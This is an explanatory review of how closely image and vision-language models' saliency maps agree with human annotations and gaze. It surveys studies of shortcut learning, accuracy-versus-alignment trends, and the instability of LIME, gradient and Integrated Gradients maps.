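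Averaging keeps analysts from choosing which maps to look at, and it cancels most of the random error. Over the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, chance would move a pointing-game average by only about 0.2 percentage points. But averaging can't remove an error that recurs on every image, such as boxes that are too large or a saliency method that gives edges too much weight.

The average also hides patterns in the individual scores. A model with an IoU of 0.5 on every photograph has the same average as one with an IoU of 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest, though only the second has a group of photographs that obviously needs investigating. A low average is therefore a reason to examine the individual inputs.

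### Coloured squares and smiling faces

Bang and colleagues first tried the score on a fault they had planted. They added a coloured square of 5 × 5 pixels to the top left corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. In one version of the data, each digit had its own colour, such as red for 0 and orange for 1, while in the other the colours were random. They trained a small convolutional network on each version and computed saliency maps with plain gradients. They used the digit itself as the human set.

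| Measure | Network trained on random colours | Network trained on revealing colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with revealing colours | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy with random colours | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Pointing game, digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Mean IoU, digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Pointing game, square | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Mean IoU, square | 0.001 | 0.222 |

A developer who had only the revealing colours would have preferred the second network for its accuracy. The developer could see the fault from the network's score of 4.8% on the digit, and could compute that score without suspecting the square.

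The pointing game exaggerates the fault, though. With random colours, the second network still identified 46.1% of the digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing, so it must often have used the digit's shape even when the colour suggested a different answer. The pointing game doesn't show this because it records only the most salient pixel, which was usually in the square.

The first network's score also needs interpretation. Its most salient pixel was off the digit in 30% of images and almost never in the square, so in those images it must almost always have been on the black background. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the empty space on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8. The human set, however, contains only white pixels.

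The second test used a bias already present in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which smiles are more common among black-haired celebrities than among blond ones. Bang and colleagues selected images to strengthen this link to 100 to 1 in the training data and 10 to 1 in the test data. They then trained one ResNet-50 to detect smiles on these images and another on a balanced selection. The biased model was slightly more accurate on the biased test data, at 93.6% against 91.8% for the balanced model. Its accuracy fell to 66.2% on balanced data, and to only 15% and 47% on the two rare combinations of hair colour and expression.

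The researchers computed the overlap scores using Grad-CAM and a region around the mouth. The most salient pixel was in that region in 0% of the images for the biased model and 26.3% for the unbiased model.

The sound model also scored low, at 26.3%. Its maps often covered the cheeks and eyes, which Bang and colleagues consider equally good evidence of a smile. Anyone who saw only that score might reasonably have rejected the model. It looks good next to the biased model's 0%, but the researchers could make that comparison only because they already knew about the hair and could balance the data. A developer who didn't suspect a bias would usually have only one model's score. A score of exactly zero would still be alarming, but most real biases are weaker than 100 to 1 and would probably produce a less clear score.

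A third experiment suggests that even one comparison model may not be enough. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the smile detector on the balanced data. For each copy, the table gives the share of images in which the most salient pixel fell in each of five parts of the face.

| Model | Accuracy | Hair | Eyes | Mouth | Nose | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 99.4% |
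| B | 92% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 100.0% |
| C | 93% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 99.9% |

Accuracy barely distinguishes the three models, while the overlap scores suggest that A relies on the mouth, B on the nose, and C on both. (The scores for skin are high for all three because that region includes most of the face.)

Model B's mouth score is almost as low as that of the biased model, even though B learned from balanced data. The two experiments used slightly different outlines of the mouth, but this can hardly explain the similarity. A mouth score near zero can therefore mean that a model has learned a bias about hair, or only that the model happened to rely on the nose in this training run. Model B's hair score shows that it did not learn the bias. Anyone who checks a model this way should score several regions, including some that ought not to matter, and train several copies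 to see how much the scores vary by chance.

B may also rely on the mouth more than its score suggests. Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50 usually start from a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, so the nose and mouth of a portrait may be in neighbouring cells, and a shift of one cell would move the highlight from one to the other. Covering the mouths and measuring accuracy again would settle this. For places where people are likely to wear masks, Bang and colleagues suggest choosing a model that doesn't depend on the mouth, and the result would help with that choice.

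### A survey of 195 image classifiers

To find out what else influences the score, Bang and colleagues computed it for 195 publicly available ImageNet classifiers with 1 million to 200 million parameters. They used ImageNet's bounding boxes as the human sets. They made saliency maps with plain gradients for all the models, and also with Grad-CAM for the 150 that contain convolutional layers.

The saliency method had a large effect. Mean IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM.

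Transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches together, scored lower than convolutional networks. But plain gradients tend to highlight rectangular blocks on transformers, and Bang and colleagues conclude that scores for the two kinds of network are not directly comparable. A transformer may score low because its maps are blocky, regardless of which parts of the image it used to recognise the object.

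The choice between IoU and the pointing game made much less difference, with a Spearman correlation of 0.902 between the two rankings of the models. The two measures can disagree sharply about which saliency method is better, but here the saliency method stayed the same while the models changed. Part of the agreement may also come from the transformers, which would raise the correlation by ranking low on both measures. The two measures could still disagree about a pair of similar models.

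High accuracy didn't guarantee high alignment, and some well-aligned models were not very accurate. Bang and colleagues suggest that some of these models may have relied on a spurious cue on the object itself, such as the red colour of apples.

Bang and colleagues found no correlation between models' explanation alignment on ImageNet and their performance on new data from CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 categories. They kept each network fixed and fitted a simple classifier to its last internal representation, using one example per category. One might expect a correlation if well-aligned models had learned what makes an object what it is.

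That result counts against using the score as a general predictor of quality, but the test was not very demanding. CIFAR-100 images typically contain a single object, as Bang and colleagues point out, so there is little background to mislead a model that depends on it. A more relevant test would run the same 195 networks on photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar places.

### Accuracy and human overlap in 84 networks

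Fel and colleagues asked whether image classifiers had become more like people or less like them as they improved. They compared 84 networks with maps ClickMe players had painted on ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they computed the Spearman correlation between the averaged human map and the network's plain gradients. They divided the mean correlation by the human ceiling of 0.66.

The best-aligned network was DenseNet121, a convolutional network from 2016, which reached 38% of this ceiling. Among more accurate networks, alignment declined. ConvNeXt, the most accurate of the 84 with 85.8% on ImageNet, reached only 22%. BagNet33, which classifies images from small patches and is only 63% accurate, also reached 22%. Alignment is therefore low for some of the less accurate networks, highest in the middle of the accuracy range, and lower for the most accurate networks.

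All of these scores are low in absolute terms. As a control, Fel and colleagues averaged the human maps over many photographs into one map, which peaks near the centre, and compared it with the human map for each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than this averaged map, which is the same for every photograph.

The researchers found similar declines on two other sets of human data, the smaller Clicktionary collection and a new experiment. In the experiment, 199 people saw grey photographs with between 1% and 100% of the important parts visible against a scrambled background. They had 550 milliseconds to look and decide whether each showed an animal. The researchers showed the networks the same pictures and scored how similarly accuracy rose for people and networks as more of the object appeared. BagNet33 came closest to people on this test.

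Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. The newer networks may be better than people at the task and use evidence that people don't, or they may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain many errors. The researchers consider the second explanation at least as likely. Overlap with human clicks can't distinguish between the two, which have quite different consequences for someone who wants to use the network.

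### Whether plain gradients explain the decline

A third possibility is that the saliency maps became worse while the networks did not become less humanlike. If plain gradients produce blocky maps on transformers, a survey with more transformers among its accurate networks would show a decline in similarity to people even if every network used the same parts of the image.

Transformers can't be the whole explanation, because only ten of the 84 networks were transformers and ConvNeXt is convolutional. But ConvNeXt's first layer cuts the image into patches much as a transformer does, so its gradients may have a similar problem.

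There is good evidence that network design affects gradients in general. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the fine, grainy noise in gradient maps to operations that shrink the image inside the network, such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced the noise. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern to a trained one, so this noise comes from the network's design, not from training. They propose filtering it out with a different cut-off for each network, chosen to make the map better reflect the network's behaviour. A rank correlation over every pixel would pick up this noise, more for some networks than for others.

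Fel and colleagues tested whether fine detail caused the decline by shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16. The decline remained both times. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, shrinking by 16 leaves a grid of 14 × 14 cells, one for each patch in a common kind of transformer. That should remove most of the graininess and the sharp edges of the blocks, but it would not correct a map that gives too much weight to whole patches in the wrong place.

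Their experiment with partly hidden animals showed a similar decline, and it is stronger evidence because it uses only the networks' answers and requires no saliency map of the network. However, it doesn't confirm the scores of individual networks. Alignment on this test had a correlation of 0.51 with alignment on ClickMe and only 0.21 with alignment on Clicktionary, and the second correlation was not statistically significant.

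With plain gradients, one transformer, the ViT, reached 28.7% of the human ceiling, a raw correlation of about 0.19. Fel and colleagues also tried attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers into one map, and its correlation with the human maps was 0.393. Even if that figure is already a share of the ceiling, it would put the ViT slightly above DenseNet121. The ViT's rank therefore depends heavily on the kind of map, although the two kinds measure different things and DenseNet121 has no attention weights to compare.

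*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), from the same laboratory, updated the survey using smoothed gradients instead of plain ones. Alignment with ClickMe again rose with accuracy up to a point and then fell steeply. The best-aligned network was now a Wide ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. It captured about 50% of the variance in the human maps. In the 2022 survey, DenseNet121 had come first, although that survey also included networks trained for robustness.

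The new top-ranked model doesn't settle the question about gradients, because adversarial training also tends to make gradients cleaner. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis, also describes a link between a network's robustness and how closely its explanations match human ones. A robust network may use more of the information people use, or its maps may simply contain less noise.

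Linsley and colleagues found a comparable reversal in data from monkeys. Researchers have long used a network's internal activity to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images. These predictions improved as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, up to about 70% accuracy, and then got worse. In a second set of recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 network with better than human accuracy, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019. The main version of this analysis doesn't use gradients, so it supports the view that something about the networks themselves has changed, but it doesn't show that they look at different parts of the image.

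*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) avoids differences in design by comparing 11 versions of the same Wide ResNet, each trained with a different mixture of two goals. The discriminative goal is to label images correctly, and the generative goal is to learn which images are likely to occur. The mixture is set by α, which ranges from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training. Agreement with ClickMe was highest at an intermediate value of α, and the same was true of the study's five other comparisons with people.

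So how a network is trained can change its overlap with people even when its design stays the same. This makes it harder to attribute every difference in the surveys to pooling or patches. But noisy gradients aren't ruled out here either, because the generative part of the training repeatedly follows the gradient of the network's output with respect to the image, and so may shape the saliency maps directly.

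The decline is probably real, since it appears in the experiment with hidden animals as well as in the maps. Its size and the position of any particular network, especially a transformer, are much less certain. Thomas Serre is an author of every study that found the decline, from ClickMe onwards. An independent survey by Bang and colleagues also found that accurate models can have low alignment, but it used boxes and doesn't describe the same rise and fall. A good next step would be for another group to repeat the comparison with gradients filtered separately for each network.

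### Captioning models and human gaze

A captioning model writes a sentence about a photograph, whereas an image classifier gives one answer. People can do the same captioning task while a camera records their eye movements. Christian and colleagues recorded the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Of these people, 22 described the scene and 27 described what someone in the picture was paying attention to.

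The researchers trained four models on the same captions. Each had an encoder, which turns the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of cells, and a decoder, which writes the caption and assigns each cell a weight for each word. The models paired one of two encoders, a convolutional network or a vision transformer (ViT), with one of two decoders, a transformer or an LSTM (an older design that processes a sentence word by word with a running memory). The researchers averaged each decoder's attention weights over the words of the caption and compared the resulting maps with gaze.

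The table gives each model's correlation with gaze as a percentage of the average correlation between two people. The last two columns repeat this after removing the effect of a map of where people looked on average in all the other photographs. That map peaks near the centre.

| Map | Attention task | Description task | Attention task, centre removed | Description task, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
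| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT encoder, LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer | 74% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT encoder, transformer | 57% | 47% | 52% | 36% |
| Average gaze on other photographs | 74% | 94% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Outlines of the people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |
| Molmo 7B | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |

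The LSTM decoders reached 81–89% of the human level and the transformer decoders 47–74%. The transformers scored lower even though the comparison favored them: each transformer decoder has 32 sets of attention weights, and Christian and colleagues used the set that best matched human gaze. The decoder accounted for 43% of the variance in alignment and the encoder for 9%.

But the better-aligned maps look very different from human gaze. People concentrated on the equivalent of about 18 to 26 of the 196 cells. The LSTM decoders spread their attention almost evenly, over the equivalent of about 195 cells, and the transformer decoders used between 91 and 148. Such flat maps could still score well because Spearman correlation uses only the order of the values. If a model gives the cell that people looked at most a weight of 0.0052 and every other cell 0.0051, that cell ranks first in both maps,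 even though the model's weights are almost equal.

The LSTM maps also changed little between tasks. For a given photograph, an LSTM decoder's maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for people and 0.35 for the transformer decoders. The LSTM decoders were therefore closer to people, adapting slightly less than people did, while the transformers adapted far more.

Much of the LSTM decoders' success came from the centre of the picture. In the description task, average gaze on other photographs did better than all four models, though it contains no information about the photograph being described. In the attention task, outlining the people did better than all four. Removing the effect of the centre lowered the LSTM decoders' scores to 54–68%. They still scored higher than the transformers with the same encoder, though one of the four differences was not statistically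 significant.

The two larger models in the table make it doubtful that transformer decoders are less human in general. Molmo and Qwen3.5 are general-purpose vision-language models, which take both images and text, and both use transformer decoders. Without the centre, Molmo came closer to human gaze than any of the four smaller models, while Qwen3.5 was at or below the level of the small transformers. Molmo's result is the best match among 784 sets of attention weights, and having so many to choose from may have helped. The difference between decoders in the main experiment could also come from their size, since the transformers had four layers and the LSTMs only one.

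These numbers all concern attention weights, which can differ from what influenced the caption. They are not evidence that hiding the cells with the most attention would change any word in the caption.

### Predicting gaze is a different task

Some recent comparisons of vision-language models with people use maps that the models produce on request. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) showed ten students 33 scenes for ten seconds each and recorded where they looked. They gave the same scenes to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and turned its answers into maps. The maps had an average Pearson correlation of 0.515 with human gaze. With the same instructions, a version of Gemini Pro reached 0.571 and a version of Claude 0.425.

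Despite the title, these maps show where the models predicted people would look, not the models' own attention. Each model was prompted to act as an expert, predict where many observers would look, and give 20 to 25 weighted points. The prompt listed faces, vehicles and hazards as priorities and recommended a mild preference for the centre. The answers therefore reflect the models' knowledge of human viewers and the guidance in the prompt. A model could predict human gaze perfectly in a street scene and still base its own judgement of the danger on a caption in the corner.

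A larger study makes it possible to compare the two kinds of map in the same models. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 on 4,887 scenes. The models had to point to the places they would look at either to find an object, such as a bottle, or to remember the scene. People had done both tasks on the same photographs.

When the object was present, Qwen's search points correlated at 0.73 with the gaze of people searching, but at only 0.15 with the gaze of people memorising. When the object was absent, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19. The results without the object are more interesting, because the model couldn't succeed by pointing at the object and had to predict where a bottle would usually be. Neither model was trained on task-specific gaze data.

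Zhang also extracted maps of attention weights from both models. These maps matched human gaze less well than the points in the models' answers, even though Zhang had used 54 other photographs to select the layers that matched people best. The maps did change with the task in the same direction. The same model can therefore get different scores for similarity to people on the same photograph, depending on whether the researcher asks it where it would look or inspects its attention weights.

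Qwen's written reasoning is another reason to distinguish the two. When the object was absent, the model often said so first and then listed places where the object might have been. If that text reflects how Qwen reached its answer, those places played no part in the decision, though Zhang notes that such text isn't necessarily a faithful record. The models also failed almost completely to predict the order in which people searched, which is consistent with their describing a plausible search rather than carrying one out.

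A saliency map can show that a model attended to the right region without showing how the model used it. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on puzzles such as mental rotation and paper folding. Its attention analysis found that models could locate the relevant parts of a puzzle but failed to reason reliably about them. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may fail less often. The puzzles are still a clear case where a model's map would overlap closely with people's even though its answer was wrong.

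### Which models the comparisons cover

The two large surveys tested only image classifiers. They left out networks that outline objects, which Fel and colleagues think might be more similar to people, as well as video, sound and text-only language models. Researchers could compute the same average for text, using datasets with highlighted words, if they applied the same saliency method and cut-off to every model.

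The makers of the most capable current models usually offer them only as a service that returns answers but not gradients or attention weights. In these studies, the vision-language models with saliency maps computed from such internal data are therefore ones that anybody can download. Methods such as LIME need only a model's outputs, but they require many altered copies of each image and some measure of how strongly the model favours its answer.

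Researchers can still compare closed models with people by looking at their mistakes. *HumanVQA* gives 960 questions about images to 153 people and 20 models, including several that are available only as a service. For each model, the researchers count the questions on which its answer differs from the majority human answer, then divide by the number expected if the model's mistakes were random. For SigLIP, a model that processes the image and the text separately, the answer differed from that of people who had seen the image for 80 milliseconds on about 370 questions, compared with about 430 expected by chance. SigLIP therefore shared these people's mistakes more often than its accuracy alone would predict.

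How models compare with people depends on how the people see the image. Models that read the image and the question together tended to share more mistakes with people who could look for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models, 13 were more accurate than people who had only a glimpse of the image and saw the question afterwards, but only 6 were more accurate than people who read the question first and had unlimited time. A claim that a model performs at a human level therefore needs to specify the viewing conditions.

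Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of a shared method than they may appear. A person may miss a sign because it is too small on the screen, while a model may miss the same sign because it relied on the background. A saliency map is one of the few ways to look for this difference in cause.

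## When saliency maps are unstable

A saliency map is unstable if it changes while the model's decision and the basis for it stay the same. The overlap score may then change for reasons unrelated to the model, and two analysts with the same model and photograph could report different patterns.

Instability is easiest to establish when only the saliency method's settings change, such as its random seed. The model and the input stay the same, so any difference between the maps must come from the method. If the input changes slightly, the maps may differ because the model used somewhat different evidence to reach the same answer. If a developer retrains the model, the maps may differ because the new model uses different evidence.

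### Real changes between training runs

The three smile detectors in the previous section were almost equally accurate, but their maps peaked on different parts of the face. This may reflect a real difference between the models. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) has a good way to study such differences. It fine-tunes 200 copies of a language model on each dataset, changing only the random seed, then keeps only the copies with similar accuracy and the texts on which all of those copies predict the same label. It explains the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which involves no random sampling, so any difference between the maps for a text comes from a difference between the models.

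Other measurements suggest that the fine details of a map often change between training runs. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) computes gradient maps for networks that plan delivery routes, using four separately trained copies of each network. Any two copies of the same network agreed on the most salient stop only about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features 95–99% of the time for one network design, but this fell to about 63% for others.

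Simulated training runs can exaggerate how unstable saliency maps are. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranks the tokens in a sentence by how much attention they receive in DistilBERT, a small language model. Adding random noise to the attention weights to imitate separate training runs made 88% of neighbouring pairs unstable, meaning they swapped order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. Across five real fine-tuning runs, only 14.5% of pairs were unstable.

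The overlap score can vary between runs of the saliency method on the same model. A developer who sees the score change after retraining should first measure this variation, because only a larger change is evidence that the model has changed.

### Random sampling in LIME

LIME alters its copies of an input at random, so a different seed can produce a different map. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, tested this on a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, which used 30 measurements to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant. They explained one prediction 100 times with LIME, using 1,000 altered copies and keeping the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently.

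They also ran LIME 20 times, and the resulting sets of five features had an average pairwise IoU of 0.59. Two sets that share four features have an IoU of 4/6, or 0.67, and two that share three have an IoU of 3/7, or 0.43, so a typical pair differed in one or two features. The sets overlapped less for a recurrent network that predicted sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, which LIME treats as 600 features. The average IoU was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so a typical pair shared about two features at most.

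The instability is greatest among features of nearly equal importance. In the tumour example, two measurements had almost the same effect, so either could rank fifth. *LEMON* (2021) points out that keeping only the top few features makes this worse, because a tiny change in a score can move a feature in or out of the set.

Using more altered copies reduces the sampling error. Zhou and colleagues' method tests whether the gap between the two leading candidates is larger than sampling error could explain, and generates more copies if it isn't. With up to 10,000 copies, the IoU for the tumour rose to 0.85. With up to 100,000, it rose to 1.0 and 0.78 for the two patients. But halving the sampling error takes about four times as many copies, and the model has to process every one. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that these runs take most of the time needed to produce an explanation.

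Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that LIME maps of ImageNet photographs also often change with the seed. The dermatologist in the Shared Interest case study saw saliency sets made of LIME's top five patches. If the patches are equal in size and all five lie on the lesion, SC is 1. If a second run replaces two of them with patches of surrounding skin, SC falls to 0.6. The figures from Zhou and colleagues cover only a few inputs and no photographs, so they don't show how often such a change would happen.

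Some users may want to see this variation. For *Saliency Cards*, Boggust and colleagues interviewed a model developer who hoped repeated runs would reveal several possible justifications for a decision. A radiologist they interviewed worried about the variation because a small area of a scan can decide a diagnosis and there may be no time to compare several maps. Repeated LIME runs can show that two features are about equally important, but a feature that appears only once may just be sampling error.

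### Baselines and constant shifts

Integrated Gradients gives the same map every time if the baseline is fixed, but someone has to choose it. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero, however much the model relies on it. For a pure black dog on white snow, a black baseline makes every dog pixel score zero, so the saliency set lies entirely on the snow and SC is 0. With a white baseline, the snow scores zero instead and SC is 1.

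Boggust and colleagues give the example of an X-ray in which black pixels show a fracture, and a black baseline makes those pixels appear unimportant. If a radiologist had outlined them, a reader could conclude from the overlap score that the model had ignored the fracture, even if its diagnosis depended on it.

Both maps of the dog can be right. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains that each baseline makes its own assumption about what it means for information to be missing. It is therefore a mistake to treat an overlap score computed with a default baseline as a property of the model alone.

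Choosing a baseline is harder for language models. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four candidates for RoBERTa: all zeros, the token that marks a hidden word, the token that pads short texts, and the average of all token representations. The hidden-word token makes sense for models trained to fill in hidden words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for one such model and notes that autoregressive models, which write one token after another, have no equivalent. These models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information, so it is unclear what a map based on either one measures.

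Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed a case in which the model's basis provably stays the same. They trained a network on handwritten digits in which black was 0 and white was 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and adjusted the network to compensate. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its weights, x the input and b a constant. If the input becomes x + m, replacing b with b − w·m cancels the shift exactly:

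w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two networks have the same weights, and their outputs and plain gradients are identical for every digit. But their maps differed for gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros.

With the original numbers, every black pixel is 0, so gradient × input gives the background a score of 0. All the salient pixels therefore lie on the digit, and the overlap score, SC, is 1 whatever the network has learned. After the shift, the white pixels are 0 instead, so the salient pixels must lie on the background or the digit's grey edges, and SC can fall almost to 0.

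Integrated Gradients gives the same map for both networks if the baseline shifts along with the input. A black baseline shifts correctly here because the value for black changes from 0 to −1. When Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every image instead of a single number, none of the baselines they tried for Integrated Gradients gave matching maps. Few analysts will meet a chequered shift by accident, but they often subtract the average colour when preparing photographs. Zero then stands for that average colour, so an analyst who uses a baseline of zeros and assumes it means black will misread the map.

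### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, added faint noise to 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 units, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The predicted label didn't change, and the network's confidence barely changed. But on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000, whether saliency was measured with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels would overlap by about 2%.

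Gradient-based saliency maps can be unstable because a gradient describes the model's slope at one exact point, and the slope of a deep network can change abruptly. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient assigns all the importance to the first number, and at (1.00, 1.01) it assigns all of it to the second, even though the output has only changed from 1.00 to 1.01.

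Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the method is working correctly in such cases, because each map accurately describes the network's sensitivity at its own input. They consider the network itself fragile. They are right if the question is how a tiny change to a pixel would affect the output. But someone comparing the map with human judgement wants to know what the evidence for "dog" was, and noise that people barely notice has probably not moved that evidence.

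The overlap score may be more stable than the map. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise didn't substantially change a map's overall shape. If 800 of the 1,000 most salient pixels are on the dog before noise is added, and 800 mostly different pixels are on it afterwards, SC is 0.80 both times. The pointing game is more sensitive to noise because it depends on a single pixel. Carefully designed changes to the image can change a map much more than random noise does without altering the prediction, so someone could also manipulate maps deliberately.

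The score can also change more than the map. Bansal and colleagues tested a method that slides a grey or blank patch over the photograph and records how the prediction changes. Making the patch one pixel larger or smaller hardly changed the maps, but the score for how well a map located the object varied with a standard deviation of about 10% of its mean. A small difference in a map can move pixels across the cut-off used in scoring.

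Paraphrasing a text is one counterpart to adding noise to an image. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) paraphrases film reviews for the language model BERT and computes saliency with SHAP, which averages a word's contribution over many combinations of words. The paper's score for explanation stability fell from 0.110 to 0.095. This drop is harder to interpret than one caused by noise in a photograph, because a paraphrase replaces some of the words and the model may have good reason to use different ones.

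### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six saliency methods on the same predictions. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often encountered disagreements between methods. In a second study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule to choose, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

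For a recurrent network that sorted news articles by topic, the researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important, out of about 44 in a typical text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words matched in the same position. This measure is strict, since random rankings would score only about 2%. If position is ignored, random rankings would share 25% of their top 11 words, while plain gradients and gradient × input, which differ by a single multiplication, shared 61%. If a person had marked exactly the 11 words that one of these two methods selected, SC would be 1 for that method and about 0.61 for the other.

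For photographs, as with the route planners, saliency methods agreed more on coarse features than on fine ones. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both score whole regions of the picture, shared 95% of their top regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, both score individual pixels. Their rank correlation was 0.001.

Methods can disagree without being unstable in the strict sense, because each may give the same map every time. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, since the methods make different assumptions about what importance means.

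Testing saliency methods on the model doesn't always settle which one to use. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven methods on a transformer that classified breast MRI scans. The test hid the most salient patches first and measured how quickly the model lost confidence. Grad-CAM and a method that combines gradients with attention weights both scored 0.336, but their maps of scans without a lesion looked noticeably different. Comparing those maps with a human annotation could give different results, and the equal scores give no reason to prefer either method.

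### How a shifted map changes the pattern

In this example, a person marks a region 5 pixels wide and 4 high in a 100-pixel image. The saliency set is a block 4 pixels wide and 3 high, which at first lies inside the region and touches its right edge. The table shows what happens as the block moves right. The model's answer is correct each time, and SC and GTC each count as high at 0.5 or above.

| Shift | Shared pixels | SC | GTC | Pattern |
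|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Human aligned |
| 1 pixel | 9 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Sufficient subset |
| 2 pixels | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Sufficient subset |
| 3 pixels | 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Sufficient context |

An analyst would describe the same decision as resting on the whole object, on part of it, or on the background.

A shift alone can't produce the context dependent pattern here, because that pattern requires GTC to be higher than SC, which can only happen if the saliency set is larger than the human set. But unless the analyst fixes the number of pixels, a new baseline or method can change the saliency set's size as well as its position, so it could produce any of the four patterns for right answers.

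### Whether averaging removes the problem

Averaging the overlap score over a dataset cancels most random error, but not error that is consistently in one direction. If a black baseline lowers SC by 0.3 for every dark object and a third of the objects are dark, the average SC is 0.1 too low, regardless of the dataset's size.

Bansal and colleagues compared saliency maps of 1,735 photographs with human outlines of the objects while varying settings such as seeds and patch sizes. For ordinary networks, the score for a single photograph varied with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Changing LIME's seed had very little effect on averages over the whole dataset, but changing the number of patches into which LIME divides a photograph had a far larger effect. One measure adds the most salient pixels to a blank image and records how quickly the model recognises it. Its standard deviation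 was 130.5 times as large when the number of patches varied as when the seed did. That measure doesn't use human data, but the number of patches also mattered much more than the seed for the comparison with human outlines.

Random errors in a map can also bias the score. Suppose the correct saliency set lies entirely inside the human set, so SC is 1 and noise can only lower it. If noise replaces a fifth of the salient pixels with random ones and the human set covers 30% of the image, SC falls to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 on average. Using more photographs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

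Noisier gradients may have lowered some networks' scores in the previous section's comparisons of whole models. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to photographs, the rank correlation between the gradients before and after was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability depends on the combination of model and saliency method. It cites research on medical images in which maps were consistently hard to reproduce across network designs.

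SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of a single input, has the same limit. Kindermans and colleagues found that it is sensitive to a constant shift in the input whenever the underlying saliency method is.

Counts of patterns can be wrong even when the errors are random. Suppose a model answers 1,000 photographs correctly and relies only on the background in 50 of them. Suppose also that instability gives each photograph a 10% chance of falling on the wrong side of the boundary for sufficient context. The analyst then finds 45 of the 50 real cases and 95 false ones. The pattern appears to cover 14% of the photographs instead of 5%, and two-thirds of the cases found are false. A larger dataset would have the same proportions.

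### Checks an analyst can run

The simplest way to check the stability of a method that uses random sampling is to run it several times on the same inputs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable if repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes two indices, one for whether LIME selects the same features each time and one for whether it gives them the same weights. *BayLIME* uses Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1.

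These indices describe the map, and the overlap score can be more or less stable than the map, so it is better to compute SC, GTC and IoU for each run and report how much they vary. For methods that always give the same map, the analyst can add faint noise to copies of the input and discard any copy that changes the model's answer.

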